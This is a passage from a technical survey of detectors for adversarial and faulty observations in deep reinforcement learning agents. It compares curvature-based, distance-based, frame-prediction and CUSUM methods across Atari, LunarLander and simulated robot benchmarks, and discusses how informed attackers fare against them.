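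Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026), in *RoAd-RL*, attacked agents in a motorway driving simulator and in LunarLander, where the agent lands a spacecraft using eight readings such as position and speed. They averaged each agent's reward over attack budgets from 0 to 0.05 and divided it by the reward without an attack, so a score of 1 means no damage. One driving agent scored 1.000 under the FGSM, PGD and JSMA attacks, and also with each of six defences that alter its observations. It had probably learned to act much the same whatever it saw. A poorly trained LunarLander agent earned 28% to 47% more reward under the three attacks than without them.

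If a test counts every altered observation as adversarial, a detector that misses attacks that do not harm the agent gets a low true positive rate.

### False alarms over an episode

If a detector has a false positive rate of $a$ per step and the steps are independent, an ordinary episode of $T$ steps has $aT$ false alarms on average, and the chance of none at all is $(1-a)^T$. At 1% and 1,000 steps, that means 10 false alarms and a chance of

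$$0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004,$$

or 0.004%, of getting through the episode without one. To keep 99% of ordinary episodes free of alarms, the rate per step would have to be about 0.001%, a thousand times lower. Just checking such a rate takes a lot of data, since a million ordinary steps would contain only about ten false alarms.

Real steps are not independent. If false alarms always came in runs of ten, a 1,000-step episode would still contain ten flagged frames on average, but these would come from an average of one run per episode. If the runs started at random, about 37% of episodes would have no false alarms. The calculation for independent steps therefore overestimates how many episodes contain a false alarm, but not how many frames the detector flags.

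An attack that lasts for many steps gives the detector many chances to catch it. A detector that flags only 40% of attacked frames would catch at least one of ten attacked frames 99.4% of the time, again assuming independence. An operator could therefore raise the alarm only when at least 4 of the last 20 frames exceed the threshold. With a 1% false positive rate per frame, fewer than 1 in 20,000 ordinary windows would trigger the alarm, compared with 98% of attacked ones. Because this rule uses earlier observations, it is a simple sequence detector, although it ignores their order. It works less well when neighbouring frames get similar scores, and an attacker can avoid it by altering only a few frames, at the moments when the choice of action matters most.

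The agent also needs something to do after an alarm. A classifier can decline to answer, but a landing spacecraft keeps falling if its agent does nothing. The detector in Mohan and colleagues' benchmark replaces each flagged observation with the last one it accepted. It uses recent observations to decide what to flag, so it is not a single-observation detector, but such a detector could respond the same way. With this detector switched on, a LunarLander agent that had scored 0.79 under FGSM scored $-2.02$. A driving agent that the attacks hadn't harmed fell to between 0.15 and 0.17.

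The LunarLander agent scored between $-2.02$ and $-2.03$ under all three attacks, which suggests that the detector's false alarms caused most of the loss in score. Each false alarm may also have made another more likely, because the spacecraft keeps moving while the agent acts on an old reading, so the next true reading differs even more from the last accepted one. This explanation is a guess, since Mohan and colleagues report rewards but not alarm rates.

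Feature squeezing, which in this benchmark rounds every observation to 16 levels, reduced the same agent's score under FGSM from 0.79 to 0.55. If the levels cover a range from $-1$ to $1$, rounding can shift a reading by up to 0.067, more than the largest attack in the test. A photograph can lose that much precision and still be recognizable, but an observation made up of eight readings has much less redundant information.

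### A detector based on curvature

*Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions* (Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen, 2023) is the most detailed study of a single-observation detector for agents. The detector measures the curvature of the policy's loss around the current frame.

The loss compares the policy's action probabilities with a target distribution $\tau$:

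$$J(s,\tau) = -\sum_a \tau(a)\log \pi(a\mid s).$$

To score a frame $s_0$, the detector uses a target distribution that assigns probability 1 to $a^*$, the policy's most probable action at $s_0$. The loss becomes $-\log\pi(a^*\mid s)$, so the label comes from the policy itself. The loss is 0.105 when the policy gives $a^*$ a probability of 90%, and it rises to 0.511 if a small change to the frame lowers that probability to 60%.

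Near $s_0$, a quadratic function approximates the loss:

$$J(s_0+\eta) \approx J(s_0) + \nabla J(s_0)\cdot\eta + \tfrac12\,\eta^\top H\,\eta.$$

Here $\eta$ is a small change to the frame and $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives. The first two terms are a straight-line prediction, and the last one describes the bend. The detection score is the difference between the actual loss and the straight-line prediction:

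$$\mathcal{L}(s_0) = J(s_0+\eta) - J(s_0) - \nabla J(s_0)\cdot\eta \approx \tfrac12\,\eta^\top H\,\eta.$$

(Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen leave out the factor of one half, which makes no difference after calibration.)

The most negative curvature in any direction would be a more natural score, but finding it requires the whole of $H$. For a single frame of 84 by 84 grey pixels, that is nearly 50 million numbers at every step. The detector checks one direction instead:

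$$\eta = \epsilon\,\frac{\mathrm{sign}(\nabla J(s_0))}{\|\nabla J(s_0)\|_2}.$$

Computing the score takes one gradient and two runs of the policy. The division makes the step longer where the gradient is small, so the score depends on the size of the gradient as well as the curvature. With the same curvature, a frame whose gradient is ten times smaller gets a score a hundred times larger.

Calibration needs only ordinary play:

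1. Let the agent play without an attack, and record the mean $\bar{\mathcal{L}}$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the score.
2. Choose a threshold $t$ so that the desired share of these frames, say 1%, lies more than $t$ standard deviations from the mean.
3. In use, flag a frame if $|\mathcal{L}(s)-\bar{\mathcal{L}}| > t\sigma$.

Suppose scores on ordinary frames average $-0.05$ with a standard deviation of 0.01, and $t$ is 3. At some frame the loss is 0.10, and the straight line predicts 0.14 after the step. If the actual loss after the step is 0.09, the score is $-0.05$, which equals the mean, and the detector does not flag the frame. If it is 0.15, the score is $+0.01$, six standard deviations above the mean, and the detector flags the frame.

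### Why an attacked frame should curve differently

Training adjusts the network's weights so that it works well across all the frames the agent visits. An attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts one frame until the loss for a wrong action is low. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen expected the attacked frame to lie near a local minimum of the loss, where the loss can't curve sharply downward in any direction.

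To make this precise, they suppose that the attacker minimises

$$f(s) = J(s,\tau) + D(s),$$

where $\tau$ now favours the action that the attacker wants, and $D$ is a convex penalty for moving away from the original frame. Assume that the attacked frame $s^*$ is a local minimum of $f$, and that the curvature of $D$ is at most $c$ in every direction. Their proposition then gives

$$\lambda_{\min}\big(\nabla^2 J(s^*,\tau)\big) \ge -c,$$

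where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the most negative curvature in any direction.

The proof is short. At a local minimum, $f$ can't bend downwards in any direction. Let $v$ be the direction of length 1 in which $J$ bends down most. Then

$$0 \le v^\top\nabla^2 f(s^*)\,v = \lambda_{\min} + v^\top\nabla^2 D(s^*)\,v \le \lambda_{\min} + c.$$

In other words, the loss can bend down only as far as the distance penalty bends up to compensate.

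The proposition doesn't cover ordinary frames, whose curvature could also be above $-c$. Only experiments can show that it is usually lower. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen also acknowledge that real attacks violate the local-minimum assumption, because they optimise other objectives and don't always converge. FGSM, for example, takes a single step, so there is no reason to expect it to end at a minimum. They argue that attacks with a fixed budget implicitly solve a similar problem, but this is doubtful for an L-infinity budget. If the loss is still falling when every pixel reaches its limit, the resulting frame can be the best within the budget whatever its curvature.

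### Seven Atari games

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen tested the score on River Raid, Road Runner, Alien, Seaquest, Boxing, Pong and Robotank. They compared it with two other methods. One is a simpler score of their own, which measures how much random noise changes the loss. The other is the odds test of Roth and colleagues, which measures how noise changes the odds between classes. The table gives the lowest and highest true positive rates over the seven games, at a 1% false positive rate per frame.

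| Attack | Curvature score | Noise score | Odds test |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.994–1.000 | 0.413–0.990 | 0.264–0.911 |
| FGSM in several steps, with momentum | 0.910–1.000 | 0.470–0.991 | 0.499–0.929 |
| Nesterov momentum | 0.865–1.000 | 0.574–0.997 | 0.517–0.925 |
| DeepFool | 0.860–0.996 | 0.268–0.936 | 0.234–0.611 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.713–0.988 | 0.119–0.785 | 0.004–0.118 |
| EAD | 0.687–0.943 | 0.212–0.743 | 0.014–0.210 |

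The curvature score is the best of the three. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, it averaged 0.855 over the seven games, compared with 0.036 for the odds test. On Seaquest, the odds test caught 0.4% of these attacks and flagged attacked frames less often than ordinary ones.

These results fit the theory less well than they seem to. Of the attacks in the table, the Carlini-Wagner attack and EAD come closest to minimising a loss plus a distance penalty, so the proposition should describe them best, but the curvature score catches them least often. The score does best on FGSM, which fits the proposition's assumption worst. The size of the alteration may matter more than whether the attack has reached a minimum, since the Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that works and FGSM makes the largest change allowed.

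The odds test had caught 99% of PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 with under 1% false positives. In games, it caught between 50% and 93% of attacks using the multi-step version of FGSM with momentum, the closest match to PGD in the table. Part of the loss therefore seems to come from the move to games, and the rest from the stronger attacks. Games may be harder because many ordinary frames have two or more actions of nearly equal value. Noise can easily change which of them ranks highest without any attack, so the threshold has to be higher. The rival detector's designers ran this comparison, and better tuning might have helped the odds test, though probably not enough to close a gap of this size.

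### An attacker who knows the curvature score

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen first tried feature matching, which alters a frame until the policy's raw scores match those of an ordinary frame with a different preferred action. In six games, this reduced the odds test's detection rate to between 0.6% and 1.6%, about what random flagging would achieve at a 1% false positive rate. The curvature score still caught 86% to 99% of the altered frames. In three of the games, it caught a larger share of them than of frames altered by the plain Carlini-Wagner attack.

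Their second attempt added the detection score to the Carlini-Wagner objective:

$$\min_{s'}\; c\cdot J(s') + \|s'-s\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}(s').$$

They replaced the sign function, which has no useful gradient, with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. They searched over the attack's settings and allowed up to 30,000 iterations. True positive rates fell in every game:

| Game | Unaware attacker | Informed attacker |
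|---|---|---|
| River Raid | 0.910 | 0.650 |
| Road Runner | 0.988 | 0.849 |
| Alien | 0.945 | 0.445 |
| Seaquest | 0.723 | 0.381 |
| Boxing | 0.856 | 0.710 |
| Pong | 0.850 | 0.712 |
| Robotank | 0.713 | 0.657 |

On average, the detector still caught 63% of attacked frames at a 1% false positive rate, far more than most image detectors caught against informed attackers. The test was also more thorough than many tests that designers run on their own detectors.

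However, the attacker could give up at most 10% of the attack's effect on the agent's performance. Suppose an agent normally scores 1,000 points and the ordinary attack brings it down to 200. The informed attacker would then have to keep the score at 280 or below. An attacker who could accept a score of 500 might have evaded the detector far more often, since Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen found that alterations became less effective as they became harder to detect. Plotting detection rate against lost reward would show how steep this trade-off is, but the paper gives only one point.

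The objective is also a poor match for the detector. The detector flags scores that are unusually low as well as unusually high, but the attack pushes $\mathcal{L}$ down without limit instead of into the normal range, so it can waste effort or even overshoot. A penalty that stops once $|\mathcal{L}-\bar{\mathcal{L}}|$ is below the threshold would suit the task better. Bryniarski and colleagues had shown in 2021 how much a weighted sum of two goals can understate an attacker's chances, but the paper doesn't test their alternative.

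Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen interpret the remaining detection rate as evidence of a fundamental trade-off between fooling the policy and keeping the score low, and cite their proposition in support. But the proposition covers an attacker who minimises $J + D$, while the informed attacker minimises $J + D + \lambda\mathcal{L}$. At a minimum of the second sum, the loss may curve downward by more than $c$ if the extra term curves upward. Nobody else appears to have published a re-test of the detector, so the figures of 0.381 to 0.849 are best read as upper limits on its detection rate against a well-designed attack.

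### Distance from ordinary game frames

*A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), tested a detector of adversarial inputs on Atari agents before Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen introduced what they describe as the first such method for reinforcement learning. Frame prediction, which the next section covers, is older still. Zhang, Sun and colleagues adapted the Mahalanobis score of Lee and colleagues by treating the agent's actions as the classes. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance from a frame's last-hidden-layer features to the nearest action class. Each action has its own covariance matrix, whereas Lee and colleagues used one for all classes. Action classes are less cleanly separated than image classes, because the policy may choose at random between two good actions, which puts nearly identical frames in different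 classes.

The threshold comes from theory instead of a set of test frames. If the features of each class follow a multivariate Gaussian distribution in $k$ dimensions, the squared distance to a frame's own class follows a chi-squared distribution with $k$ degrees of freedom. With ten dimensions and a 1% false positive rate, the detector would flag any squared distance above 23.2. Zhang and colleagues state that the detection score follows this distribution, which isn't quite right, because the score is the smallest of the distances to all the classes and so can be lower than the distance to the frame's own class. The true false positive rate is therefore at most the nominal one if the Gaussian assumption holds. If it doesn't hold, the rate could be anything, and it would be better to set the threshold from a run of ordinary play.

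An agent may already be receiving corrupted observations while the detector is being calibrated, a problem that image studies seldom face. A few extreme frames can inflate the covariance so much that later extreme frames no longer stand out. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tried a robust estimate, which uses only the fixed-size subset of frames whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. When some calibration frames were contaminated, the robust version did as well as the ordinary one or significantly better.

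The detector also ran during training, when the policy's features keep changing. It re-estimated its means and covariances over a moving window, and the system removed flagged frames from the training data. This reduced the harm that corrupted observations did to learning.

The experiments covered three kinds of abnormal frame: random noise, frames from other games, and FGSM images designed to make the agent choose its least likely action. The FGSM attack targets only the policy, so it tests the detector against an attacker who is unaware of it. FGSM is also the easiest attack to detect in nearly every other study. Frames from other games are even easier to detect, and detecting them is little evidence that a detector can catch small alterations.

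### Image detectors against a temporal attack

Newer attacks take the whole episode into account. In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, He, Yu and colleagues (2026) introduced AAT, which uses a trained transformer to choose each alteration based on the earlier observations, actions and alterations. It favours alterations predicted to reduce the agent's long-run reward the most.

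Two image detectors, EPS-AD and Layer Regression, were tested on 1,000 altered game states from each of nine attacks. EPS-AD compares an image's diffusion-model gradients with those of ordinary images. Layer Regression uses the fact that an attack disturbs some layers of a network more than others. The table gives the share of altered states that each detector flagged.

| Detector | Game | FGSM | AAT |
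|---|---|---|---|
| EPS-AD | Pong | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| EPS-AD | Seaquest | 0.87 | 0.43 |
| EPS-AD | Qbert | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Layer Regression | Pong | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| Layer Regression | Seaquest | 0.81 | 0.39 |
| Layer Regression | Qbert | 0.80 | 0.42 |

The detectors caught AAT roughly half as often as FGSM, although AAT doesn't take either detector into account. AAT did about as much damage as FGSM. An attacker with full access to one Seaquest agent, which normally scored 2,385 points, could reduce its score to 17 with FGSM and 18 with AAT.

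Results for the other seven attacks don't support the idea that planning over time makes an attack harder to detect in single frames. On Pong, EPS-AD flagged 45% of states from AAT, 43% from AdvRL-GAN, which generates alterations with a neural network, and 44% from PIA. With 1,000 states per attack, these differences are within chance, even though He et al. criticise both kinds of attack, AdvRL-GAN and PIA, for ignoring earlier alterations. AAT also makes smaller alterations than the attacks they compared it with visually, which could explain much of its advantage over FGSM.

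The comparison gives no false positive rates. EPS-AD detects 45% of adversarial frames from AAT on Pong, which would be quite useful over a long episode if it raised almost no false alarms, but a detector that flagged 45% of all frames at random would match that rate. The table, including its FGSM column, can therefore show which attacks are harder to detect but not whether either detector works on games.

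Some of the paper's other numbers appear to have been copied incorrectly. For Qbert, each of the nine attacks has the same average reward, to two decimal places, whether the attacker had full access to the agent or none, although the reported spreads differ. Two separate sets of experiments would not produce these matches. Several columns for Seaquest have the same problem. The detection rates come from a different experiment and may be correct, but they need an independent check before anyone relies on them.

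### Out-of-distribution scores for agents

Several studies ask whether an agent can recognise that it is in an unfamiliar situation. Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*, used the entropy of the policy,

$$H(s) = -\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\log\pi(a\mid s),$$

which is high when the agent is undecided. The idea is that an agent should be less decided in situations it hasn't met in training. The score costs almost nothing, because the policy computes these probabilities anyway. In environments from a procedural generator, which can produce new levels on demand, it was competitive with the leading methods that learn only from ordinary data. These were tests on unfamiliar situations, not on attacks.

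Policy entropy is closely related to the maximum softmax probability, and attackers can control it in the same way. With four actions, a policy that gives each the same probability has an entropy of 1.39 nats. An attack that raises the probability of a bad action to 97% and leaves 1% for each of the others lowers the entropy to 0.17, so the agent appears unusually confident. Entropy can also be high in familiar situations where the choice of action doesn't matter, such as when the ball in Pong is far away, so a threshold on it would raise false alarms there.

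*Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro, 2021) compared three methods that estimate a network's uncertainty. The benchmark changed the environment's physics for agents that work from sensor readings and corrupted the observations for agents that work from images. Ensembles, which measure how much several trained networks disagree, detected these changes best and most consistently across environments.

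The benchmark covers natural shifts and corruptions, not attacks. Corruption looks more like an attack than a change in gravity does, but it isn't designed to mislead a particular policy. An attacker with access to all the networks in an ensemble can search for an input that makes them agree on a wrong action. A detector can therefore do well on this benchmark and still be poor at detecting attacks.

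Changes to an environment's physics also raise a problem that doesn't exist for photographs. If gravity is slightly stronger, a reading of height and speed may be ordinary, and only the change from one reading to the next is abnormal. A single-observation detector can detect the difference only indirectly, if the agent copes badly and ends up in states it rarely saw in training.

In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) built a benchmark that separates these cases. They injected nine kinds of fault into the play of a LunarLander agent and compared eight detectors, some based on distance or density and others on changes over time. To create faults in the observations or their timing, they altered recordings of normal play. For faults in the actions or the physics, they reran the environment with the fault in place, because the agent's responses to such a fault determine its later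 observations.

They also compare each score after a fault starts with scores from the same time steps of undisturbed play. A spacecraft is high and fast early in an episode and close to the ground later. If a fault starts halfway through, a score that rises as the ground gets closer will separate the faulty steps from the earlier ones, even if it doesn't respond to the fault. In tests of attacks, an agent that an attacker has already misled may reach unusual positions, where a density score may flag frames that nobody has altered. Calibration on undisturbed play doesn't reveal how often this happens.

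Several of the detectors identified altered observations with high accuracy. It was much harder to detect delayed observations and faults that change how the environment responds to the agent's actions. A delayed reading is a real state of the spacecraft from a few steps earlier, so on its own it contains no sign of a fault.

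## Detectors that use more than one observation

The simplest way to use several observations is to pool them and ignore their order. Grosse and colleagues did this in 2017 with a test based on the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The test detected simple attacks but missed Carlini-Wagner images, even with all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images in the pool. Detectors for agents can also use the order by checking whether each observation follows from earlier ones and from the agent's actions. The order can carry information that no single observation contains, but only experiments can show how much of it a detector can use.

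### Pools of images

The MMD compares a reference set of ordinary images, $x$, with a set of recent images, $y$:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)],$$

where the kernel $k$ measures how similar two images are. If both sets come from the same distribution, a mixed pair is as similar as a pair from within one set, and the result is zero apart from chance. A permutation test estimates how large the chance differences are. It shuffles the two sets together, splits them at random many times and recomputes the value for each split. If the real split gives a larger value than 95% of the random ones, the test flags the recent set as a whole. Its false alarm rate is then 5% per set.

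The weakness of the MMD is that it needs many images, as Zhou, Tian and colleagues found in *USAD* (2026). They applied it to the classifier's inner features and not to pixels. It flagged 91% of adversarial sets of 100 images, 78% of sets of 50, and 59% of sets of 20. They argue that the MMD responds mainly to a shift in the average, whereas attacks also change how widely the features spread. Their own test therefore measures spread directly. With a Gaussian kernel, every image has a similarity of 1 to itself, so the spread of a set is

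$$V = 1 - \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')].$$

Suppose that two ordinary images have an average similarity of 0.50, two adversarial images 0.40, and a mixed pair 0.44. The MMD formula gives $0.50 + 0.40 - 0.88 = 0.02$, while the spreads are 0.50 and 0.60, a difference of 0.10. Detection depends on how large each difference is relative to its chance variation. With enough images, the MMD would also detect a change in spread, so the new statistic matters mainly for small sets. A second statistic compares how the features vary when random noise is added to each image, much like Roth and colleagues' noise test for single images.

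With both statistics, Zhou and colleagues detected nearly every set of ten images at an L-infinity budget of 4/255, and the older tests trailed by at least 24.8%. This supports the suspicion that the 2017 test failed because it compared pixels. But the comparison isn't exact, because 4/255 is about five times the average change per value in the Carlini-Wagner images that the 2017 test failed on.

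They also mixed ordinary images into the sets, reducing the adversarial share to as little as 20%. One adversarial image in a set of ten is only 10%, which is below the range they tested, and an attacker who needs only one success may send only one. A service that tests a million images a day in sets of ten would run 100,000 tests. At a 5% false alarm rate, it would get 5,000 false alarms a day, each for a whole set rather than a particular image.

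A more basic difficulty for agents is that the permutation test assumes ordinary recent images are like a random draw from the reference set. Ten consecutive video frames are far more alike than ten random ones, so a test of spread could flag nearly every ordinary stretch of video. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that harmless changes in the data can trigger their test. They also report that it withstood an adaptive attack, but the attack was their own, and such self-evaluations have a poor record.

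### Query histories

A query-history detector looks for the many similar requests that an attacker without access to gradients has to send. It stores each user's recent images, or short numerical summaries of them, and flags the user if too many stored images are unusually close to a new one. A density score, by contrast, flags an input that has too few close neighbours in the training data.

Suppose an ordinary user's photographs are at least 10 apart in L2 distance, and an attacker sends 2,000 variants of one picture, all within a distance of 1 of each other. A rule that flags any image with 50 stored neighbours closer than 2 would stop the attack at the 51st request. It would rarely flag ordinary users' images, unless they upload bursts of nearly identical photographs.

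This method protects only against attackers who search by querying the model under attack. An attacker who has the model's parameters, or who crafts the image on a different model and hopes it transfers, needs only one request. Attackers who do search can spread their queries over many accounts. The method is also useless for a camera that feeds an agent, because ordinary consecutive frames are near-copies of each other.

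### Predicting the current frame

An attacker who alters the current frame can no longer change the frames that the agent has stored or the actions it has taken. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, used these to work out what the current frame should look like:

1. A prediction network takes the last $m$ frames and actions and produces a predicted frame $\hat{x}_t$.
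2. The policy computes its action probabilities twice, for the predicted frame and for the observed frame $x_t$.
3. The detection score is the total difference between the two sets of probabilities:

$$s_t = \sum_a \big|\pi(a\mid \hat{x}_t) - \pi(a\mid x_t)\big|.$$

4. If the score exceeds a threshold, the detector flags the frame and the agent acts on the predicted frame instead.

In a game with the actions up, stay and down, the policy might give them probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 for the predicted frame. For an ordinary observed frame, it might give 0.76, 0.18 and 0.06, which produces a score of 0.08. For an attacked frame, it might give 0.10, 0.15 and 0.75, which produces a score of 1.40 out of a possible 2.

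The score compares actions, not pixels, so a blurred background in the predicted frame doesn't matter if the policy's output doesn't depend on the background. The detector also misses alterations that leave the action unchanged, which is usually acceptable. The score is less reliable when the policy gives its top actions similar probabilities, because a small prediction error can then change those probabilities a lot.

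The attacker may also have altered the stored frames if the attack began earlier. Lin and colleagues argue that this hardly affects the prediction, because the attacker crafted those alterations to fool the policy, which is a different network. When they attacked 200 frames in a row, the score still tracked the attack.

The detector was tested on Pong, Seaquest, Freeway, Chopper Command and Ms. Pac-Man. For each game, the prediction network was trained on a million frames, recorded while the agent took random actions 30% of the time. The attacks were FGSM, its iterative version BIM, and one by Carlini and Wagner. All had an L-infinity budget of 0.003, less than one grey level out of 255, and perturbed the observation at each time step with a probability of one half. The attacker knew the policy's parameters but did not know about the detector.

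The three rival detectors each used a single observation. Two of them, feature squeezing and the dropout check, were applied to the policy's output. The third was an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input. Lin and colleagues counted an altered frame as adversarial only if it changed the agent's action. Frame prediction compared favourably with all three detectors in every game and against every attack, although the results are reported only as curves.

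This is the most direct evidence that earlier observations help a detector of adversarial inputs. The autoencoder is the best-controlled comparison, because it had nearly the same architecture and the same amount of training data as the prediction network. The main difference is that the autoencoder started from the altered frame, while the prediction network started from earlier frames and actions. It isn't clear how much the actions contributed, since there was no version of the predictor without them. The other detectors also used a little history, because each observation was a stack of four frames covering about a quarter of a second of play. The comparison also lacked a much stronger single-observation detector, the curvature score of Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen, which didn't exist yet.

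The curves plot the true positive rate against precision. The attacker altered about half of all frames in these tests, and precision would be much lower if attacks were rare.

Detection also depended on how accurate the predictions were. In Pong, Lin and colleagues tested the detector with versions of the prediction network saved at six stages of training, and detection improved as the network's error fell. They expect the method to work well in games and controlled robotics but to have trouble on an open road, where much of what happens next is unpredictable.

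Acting on the predicted frame kept rewards high even when a large share of the steps was attacked, whereas taking a random action after each alarm did not. Replaying the last accepted observation, which ruined the LunarLander agent's performance in Mohan and colleagues' benchmark, makes the agent act on a frame that becomes more out of date with every step. A predicted frame takes the agent's latest action into account.

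Lin and colleagues didn't test an informed attacker, but they considered two strategies. The attacker could start altering frames $m$ steps early to corrupt the prediction, but this would give the detector more altered frames to catch. The attacker could also craft frames that make the network predict an adversarial frame. Lin and colleagues objected that no known prediction network had been shown to do this, but that only shows that nobody had tried. The prediction network is differentiable, so an attacker can run a gradient search through it and the policy together.

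### Rebuilding a sequence of sensor readings

Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (*Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*, 2022) protected simulated walking and running robots, whose observations are lists of sensor readings. Their detector is a recurrent autoencoder, which carries information from one step to the next. It learns to reproduce ordinary sequences, and flags an observation if any reading differs from its reconstruction by more than a threshold. A second recurrent autoencoder, the denoiser, then estimates the true readings and passes them to the policy.

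The detector trained only on ordinary sequences. The denoiser needed altered ones, and Xiong and colleagues made these by attacking recorded observations, so that no robot had to fall over during training. They used two attacks for this and tested on four:

- The opposite attack changes the policy's action as much as possible.
- The Q-function attack looks for the alteration whose resulting action has the lowest predicted future reward.
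- The "optimal" attack uses a second agent, trained to choose alterations that reduce the robot's reward.
- The enchanting attack plans a harmful series of actions and alters the observations to steer the policy towards them.

On ordinary runs, the detector raised false alarms on at most 5% of steps. Under attack, it missed fewer than 4% of altered observations. When the opposite attack was used on one policy for Hopper, a one-legged robot, the detector missed almost no altered observations, but its F1 score fell to 0.82, which means about 30% of its alarms were false.

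High detection rates didn't always restore the reward. One policy for Ant, a four-legged robot, earned 5,538 without an attack. The defence raised its reward from $-351$ to 5,404 under the opposite attack, but only from $-157$ to 1,042 under the Q-function attack. The denoiser may be part of the problem, because even a small error in the estimated readings can matter when the robot is about to fall.

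These results are against real attacks, but they don't measure how much using a sequence helps, because Xiong and colleagues compared their defence with a robustly trained policy, not a single-observation detector. An autoencoder without memory might have done nearly as well.

Xiong and colleagues also attacked the policy, denoiser and detector together. In the worst case, this lowered the defended reward by a further 28%, but in 23 of the 40 combinations of robot, policy and attack, the reward rose, by up to 63%. Knowing about the defence can't make the best attack weaker, so the search must have missed better alterations in those 23 cases, and it may have missed them in the others too. The 28% is therefore a lower limit on the damage an informed attacker can do. They attribute the difficulty of this attack partly to randomness in the autoencoders, which may only have masked the gradients.

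### Faults in the sensors and faults in the physics

Most other detectors for trajectories have been tested on faults rather than attacks. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) divides these faults into two groups. A sensory anomaly, such as a smudge on a camera lens, changes the agent's observations but not the environment's dynamics, which are the probabilities $p(s'\mid s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. A semantic anomaly, such as stronger gravity, changes the dynamics. The word "semantic" comes from image classification, where it refers to a change in the classes themselves.

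An adversarial input is a sensory anomaly by this definition. The distinction is clear to someone who can inspect the simulator, but a detector has only the observations and actions. If a position sensor starts to drift, the robot appears to slide sideways, as it would in a wind. The agent's response makes the distinction harder to draw, because the agent steers against a movement that isn't happening and so reaches states it would otherwise have avoided.

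Unlike an attacker, a broken sensor doesn't choose its errors to avoid detection, so the results below are not true positive rates for attacks.

### Learned dynamics and recurrent predictors

In 2023, Haider and colleagues proposed the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM), a widely used detector of this type. As Nasvytis and colleagues describe it, several networks learn from ordinary play to predict a probability distribution over the next state from the current state and action. The detection score measures how badly the actual next state fits these predictions. Unlike Lin and colleagues' score, this one compares states, so it also responds to changes that don't affect the agent's choice of action.

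PEDM uses only one transition at a time. Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, had already built predictors with a memory of everything observed so far. Five recurrent networks each generate eight possible values for the observation, and the score is the average distance between these 40 samples and the actual observation $o_t$:

$$A_t = \frac{1}{40}\sum_{i=1}^{40}\big\|o_t - \hat{o}_t^{(i)}\big\|_1.$$

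They tested this on seven simulated environments with eight faults, such as a sensor stuck at zero, a slowly drifting sensor, wind and altered gravity. They chose faults that didn't make the agent fail immediately, because a crash is easy to detect and a warning at that point is too late.

Recurrent memory seemed to improve detection. In Acrobot, a two-link pendulum that has to swing upwards, the area under the ROC curve was 89.0% with recurrent memory and 78.3% without it. In Ant, it was 86.5% with memory and 79.8% without. The version without memory still received a window of recent observations, so these figures compare two ways of using history, not the effect of removing it.

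Averaged over four kinds of predictor, the area was between 92% and 96% for sensor faults but only 77% to 83% for changes in the physics. Having the network predict 10 or 20 steps ahead made a slowly drifting sensor easier to detect, because the drift looks normal from one step to the next. For faults with an immediate effect, predicting one step ahead was usually best.

### Adding up weak evidence

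A fault may raise the score at every step without ever pushing it above a sensible threshold. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) rule, which Page published in 1954, adds up the excess:

$$S_t = \max\big(0,\; S_{t-1} + A_t - \bar{A} - k\big),$$

where $\bar{A}$ is the average score in ordinary play and $k$ is a small allowance. The detector raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. Resetting negative sums to zero stops a long quiet period from building up credit that would delay a later alarm.

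Suppose that $\bar{A}=0.40$, $k=0.05$ and $\tau=0.50$, and that a fault begins at step 4.

| Step | Score $A_t$ | $A_t - 0.45$ | Running sum $S_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | −0.07 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.47 | +0.02 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.41 | −0.04 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.55 | +0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.60 | +0.15 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.52 | +0.07 | 0.32 |
| 7 | 0.58 | +0.13 | 0.45 |
| 8 | 0.61 | +0.16 | 0.61 |

The alarm comes at step 8, the fifth faulty step. A rule that flagged single scores above 0.70 would have missed the fault entirely.

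With this rule, Danesh and Fern detected faults after about five to seven steps on average. But the rule also raised alarms on 9% to 18% of ordinary steps, depending on the environment. At 10%, an ordinary episode of 1,000 steps would have about 100 false alarms. Danesh and Fern call for an improvement by orders of magnitude.

Nasvytis and colleagues also used CUSUM, but set the threshold so that only 1% of ordinary *episodes* should raise an alarm, a far more practical target. Two details of their rule could push the actual rate above 1%. First, it has no allowance $k$, so chance fluctuations in ordinary play keep accumulating and longer episodes are more likely to raise a false alarm. Second, the published procedure resets negative sums to zero in use but not when it computes the threshold. Sums without the reset reach lower peaks, so the threshold comes out too low. If ordinary scores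 fluctuate independently around their average, this mismatch would raise the false alarm rate over a long episode from 1% to about 2%.

They describe the rule as optimal in the information-theoretic sense, which is true when $A_t$ is the logarithm of the ratio of an observation's probability under the fault to its probability in ordinary play. Their detector doesn't use this ratio, which a designer can't compute without knowing the fault. CUSUM is still a sensible way to combine the scores it does use, but the optimality result doesn't apply to them.

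### Many features or two

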